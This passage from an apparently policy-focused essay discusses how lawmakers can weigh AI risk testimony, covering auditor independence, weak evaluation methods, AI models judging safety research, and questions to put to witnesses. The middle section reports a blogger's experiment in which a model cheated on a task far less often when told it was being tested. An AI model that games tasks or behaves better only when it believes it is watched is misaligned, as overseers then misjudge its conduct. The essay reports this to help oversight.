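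Private verifiers might be quicker to hire. Their independence would depend mostly on who chose and paid them, as Duflo's experiment with pollution auditors showed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had Congress's own auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version. Companies may have to hire verifiers before any bill passes, because Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given the leading developers until 31 December to engage outside safety auditors.

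The most serious objection to all three bills is that their tests will be unreliable if the methods behind them are poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, warned that the blueprint's main requirements relied on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. Without published methods, outsiders would find a government decision to block a model as hard to assess as a company's decision to release it. ARI (2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was already regularly stopping releases on "unspecified criteria". Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force, and by then evaluators would face models very different from those they had prepared for.

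Better access may not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The previous version cheated 57% of the time without that line and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But an inspector who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the line. Another blogger, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic reports how often its models seem to notice a test but says little about how much this changes what they do.

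### An AI model as referee

A committee that can't find a neutral expert could ask an AI model which witness is right. In one of the debate experiments, AI judges did better than people on disputed claims about Covid-19, but those claims had known answers and the model could draw on extensive writing about the pandemic.

*TASTE* more closely resembles a dispute about AI risk. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could tell good safety research from bad when there is no answer key. They used an AI model to write research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them. The team kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. They estimated that another researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

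Guessing at random would give a score of 60% or more about one time in 25, and the team tested many models, so even the best result may be partly due to luck. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could easily produce, and two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%. The test used only 92 pairs, which is too few to show reliably which model is best.

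The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals are good. It may also have been too rushed. One reader who commented on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had also had too little time and information. The models might do better with more of both. But there is no good evidence yet that a model can judge a dispute between AI safety specialists, and the companies that make the best models are parties to the dispute.

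Committee staff could safely give a language model more modest jobs, such as finding any passage in a 300-page safety document that contradicts a witness's summary. A clerk can then read the passage and check whether it does.

### Questions for every witness

A committee without the time or money for any of these procedures can still get some of their benefits by sending every witness the same questions in advance.

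- What event is your probability for, and by what date? The estimates that lawmakers heard in the autumn of 2026 were for several different events, from losing control of AI to extinction.
- What evidence first persuaded you, and which other witnesses rely on it? In Goldman's analysis, ten experts who follow one source may add little to what the first of them said.
- Which of your opponents' claims do you accept? The worried and sceptical forecasters were 20 points apart on this century, but much closer in relative terms on the next thousand years.
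- What could happen in the next two years that would change your estimate, and by how much? Nobody answered Russell Alexander when he asked something like this about swine flu.
- Will you give us all your dated forecasts, including the wrong ones? In Sah's experiments, people were least interested in checking the records of confident advisers, who needed checking most.
- Who chose and paid the people who tested this system, and can they publish without permission? The auditors in Gujarat were more honest when the plants did not choose or pay them.
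- Could the system tell that it was in a test, and what did it do when it couldn't? Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it was told about the test.
- Who in your organisation disagrees with you, and may they write to us directly? The officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know that engineers had objected the night before.
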